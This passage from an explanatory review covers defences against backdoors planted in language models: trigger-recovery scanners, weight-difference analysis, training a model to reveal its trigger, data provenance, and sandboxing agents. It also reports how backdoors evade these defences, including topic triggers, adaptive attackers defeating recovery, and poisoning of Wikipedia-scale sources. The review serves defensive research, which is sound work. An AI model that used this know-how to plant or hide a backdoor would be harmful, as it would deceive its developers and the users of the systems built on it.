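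The scanner works without prior information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code, and none of 13 clean models. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

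The scanner has less to detect when the trigger is a subject or an attitude, because such triggers have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. This tested only the scanner's memorisation step, with a simpler sampling procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for this kind of trigger using the model's internal representations, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

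Li and colleagues study language models used as classifiers, where the defender has some clean examples of each class. The main difficulty is that many ordinary words act like triggers. In a film-review classifier with a planted three-word trigger, words of praise pushed reviews towards "positive" more strongly than the trigger did, and the trigger's most effective word ranked only 830th. They added a penalty for words that move the model's internal state in the direction of ordinary positive reviews. The trigger word then ranked second, because the trigger changes the answer in a different way from ordinary praise.

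The search builds a phrase one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. Across ten models, each with a three-token trigger, it recovered all 30 trigger tokens when the poisoned examples had false labels and 25 when the labels were correct. The best alternative recovered 12. The search took about 23 hours per model in one test, while a faster version that detects a backdoor without recovering its trigger took 20 minutes.

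Li and colleagues also compared two amounts of poison, chosen to give success rates above 80% and above 95%. On one small model, the slower search detected nine or ten of every ten backdoored models at either amount. The faster version detected seven to nine at the lower amount and nine or ten at the higher. So less poison made a working backdoor only slightly harder to find. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports that the same kind of search recovered 24 to 30 of 30 trigger tokens on four models that generate free text.

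Khilar's method searches for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so the method selects tokens that score unusually high compared with several clean fine-tuned models. The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models had fewer than 400 million weights. Khilar found that attackers who knew the method could reduce its recovery rate to zero without weakening the backdoor.

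All these results come from backdoors planted by fine-tuning, often with a much larger poison fraction than the pretraining attacks used. None of the studies tested whether a defender could recover a trigger planted by 250 documents scattered through a pretraining dataset. A model may learn such a backdoor without memorising the documents well enough for Bullwinkel and colleagues' Microsoft scanner to find them.

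### Training the backdoor away

A developer who hasn't found a trigger can keep training on clean data and hope the backdoor fades. As earlier sections described, it may fade only slowly or survive every later stage of training, and matching clean data can strengthen it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier study of deliberately backdoored language models in which standard safety training didn't remove the backdoors, and training on adversarial prompts made them harder to detect.

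Training works much better once the defender knows the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. The model proposes a candidate, and the researchers attach it to ten requests that should bring out the hidden behaviour. The more often the behaviour appears, the larger the model's reward. Across five backdoors, the average overlap between the proposed and true triggers ranged from 0.54 to 1.00, where 1 is an exact match, compared with at most 0.008 before this training.

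Shen and colleagues then added about 1,000 examples that paired the recovered triggers with safe answers. The success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests fell from 79.4% to 4.7%, although the original poisoned examples were still in the training set. Similar training with triggers recovered by two less accurate methods left the rate above 71%.

The method would be harder to use against an unknown attack, because the defender must know what kind of misbehaviour to look for and have the poisoned dataset. Its first stage retrains the model on that dataset with questions and answers swapped. Poisoned examples made up 10% to 20% of the dataset, or 1,000 to 2,000 examples, so the results don't show that the method works when an attack uses far fewer.

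### Checking sources and limiting actions

Developers can track data provenance, meaning where training data came from, and prefer sources they have reason to trust. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends giving less weight to anonymous web text. If the poison count determines success, using a random 40% of the documents from a suspect source would cut 250 poisoned documents to about 100, but it would also discard 60% of the clean ones. That study did not measure how much protection down-weighting gives, and well-known sources aren't necessarily safe. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset, which is more than the 0.1% the agent backdoor needed.

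Provenance matters for fine-tuning data and downloaded models too. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that either can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program.

Limits on what an agent may execute work differently, because they don't depend on finding the poison or the trigger. Whatever activates the backdoor, the agent still has to issue a command, and the operator can check that command before it runs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists several ways to do this:

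- run the agent in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer
- give it only the permissions that its task requires
- allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones
- use a classifier to screen commands.

The case for these measures is strong in principle, but the study didn't test any of them against its backdoor. A person who has just asked the agent to set something up might well approve a download, so the check would have to cover where the program comes from. Screening commands does little against a backdoor that makes the model give a false medical answer or write subtly insecure code, because the harm is in the text and the agent may never issue a suspicious command.
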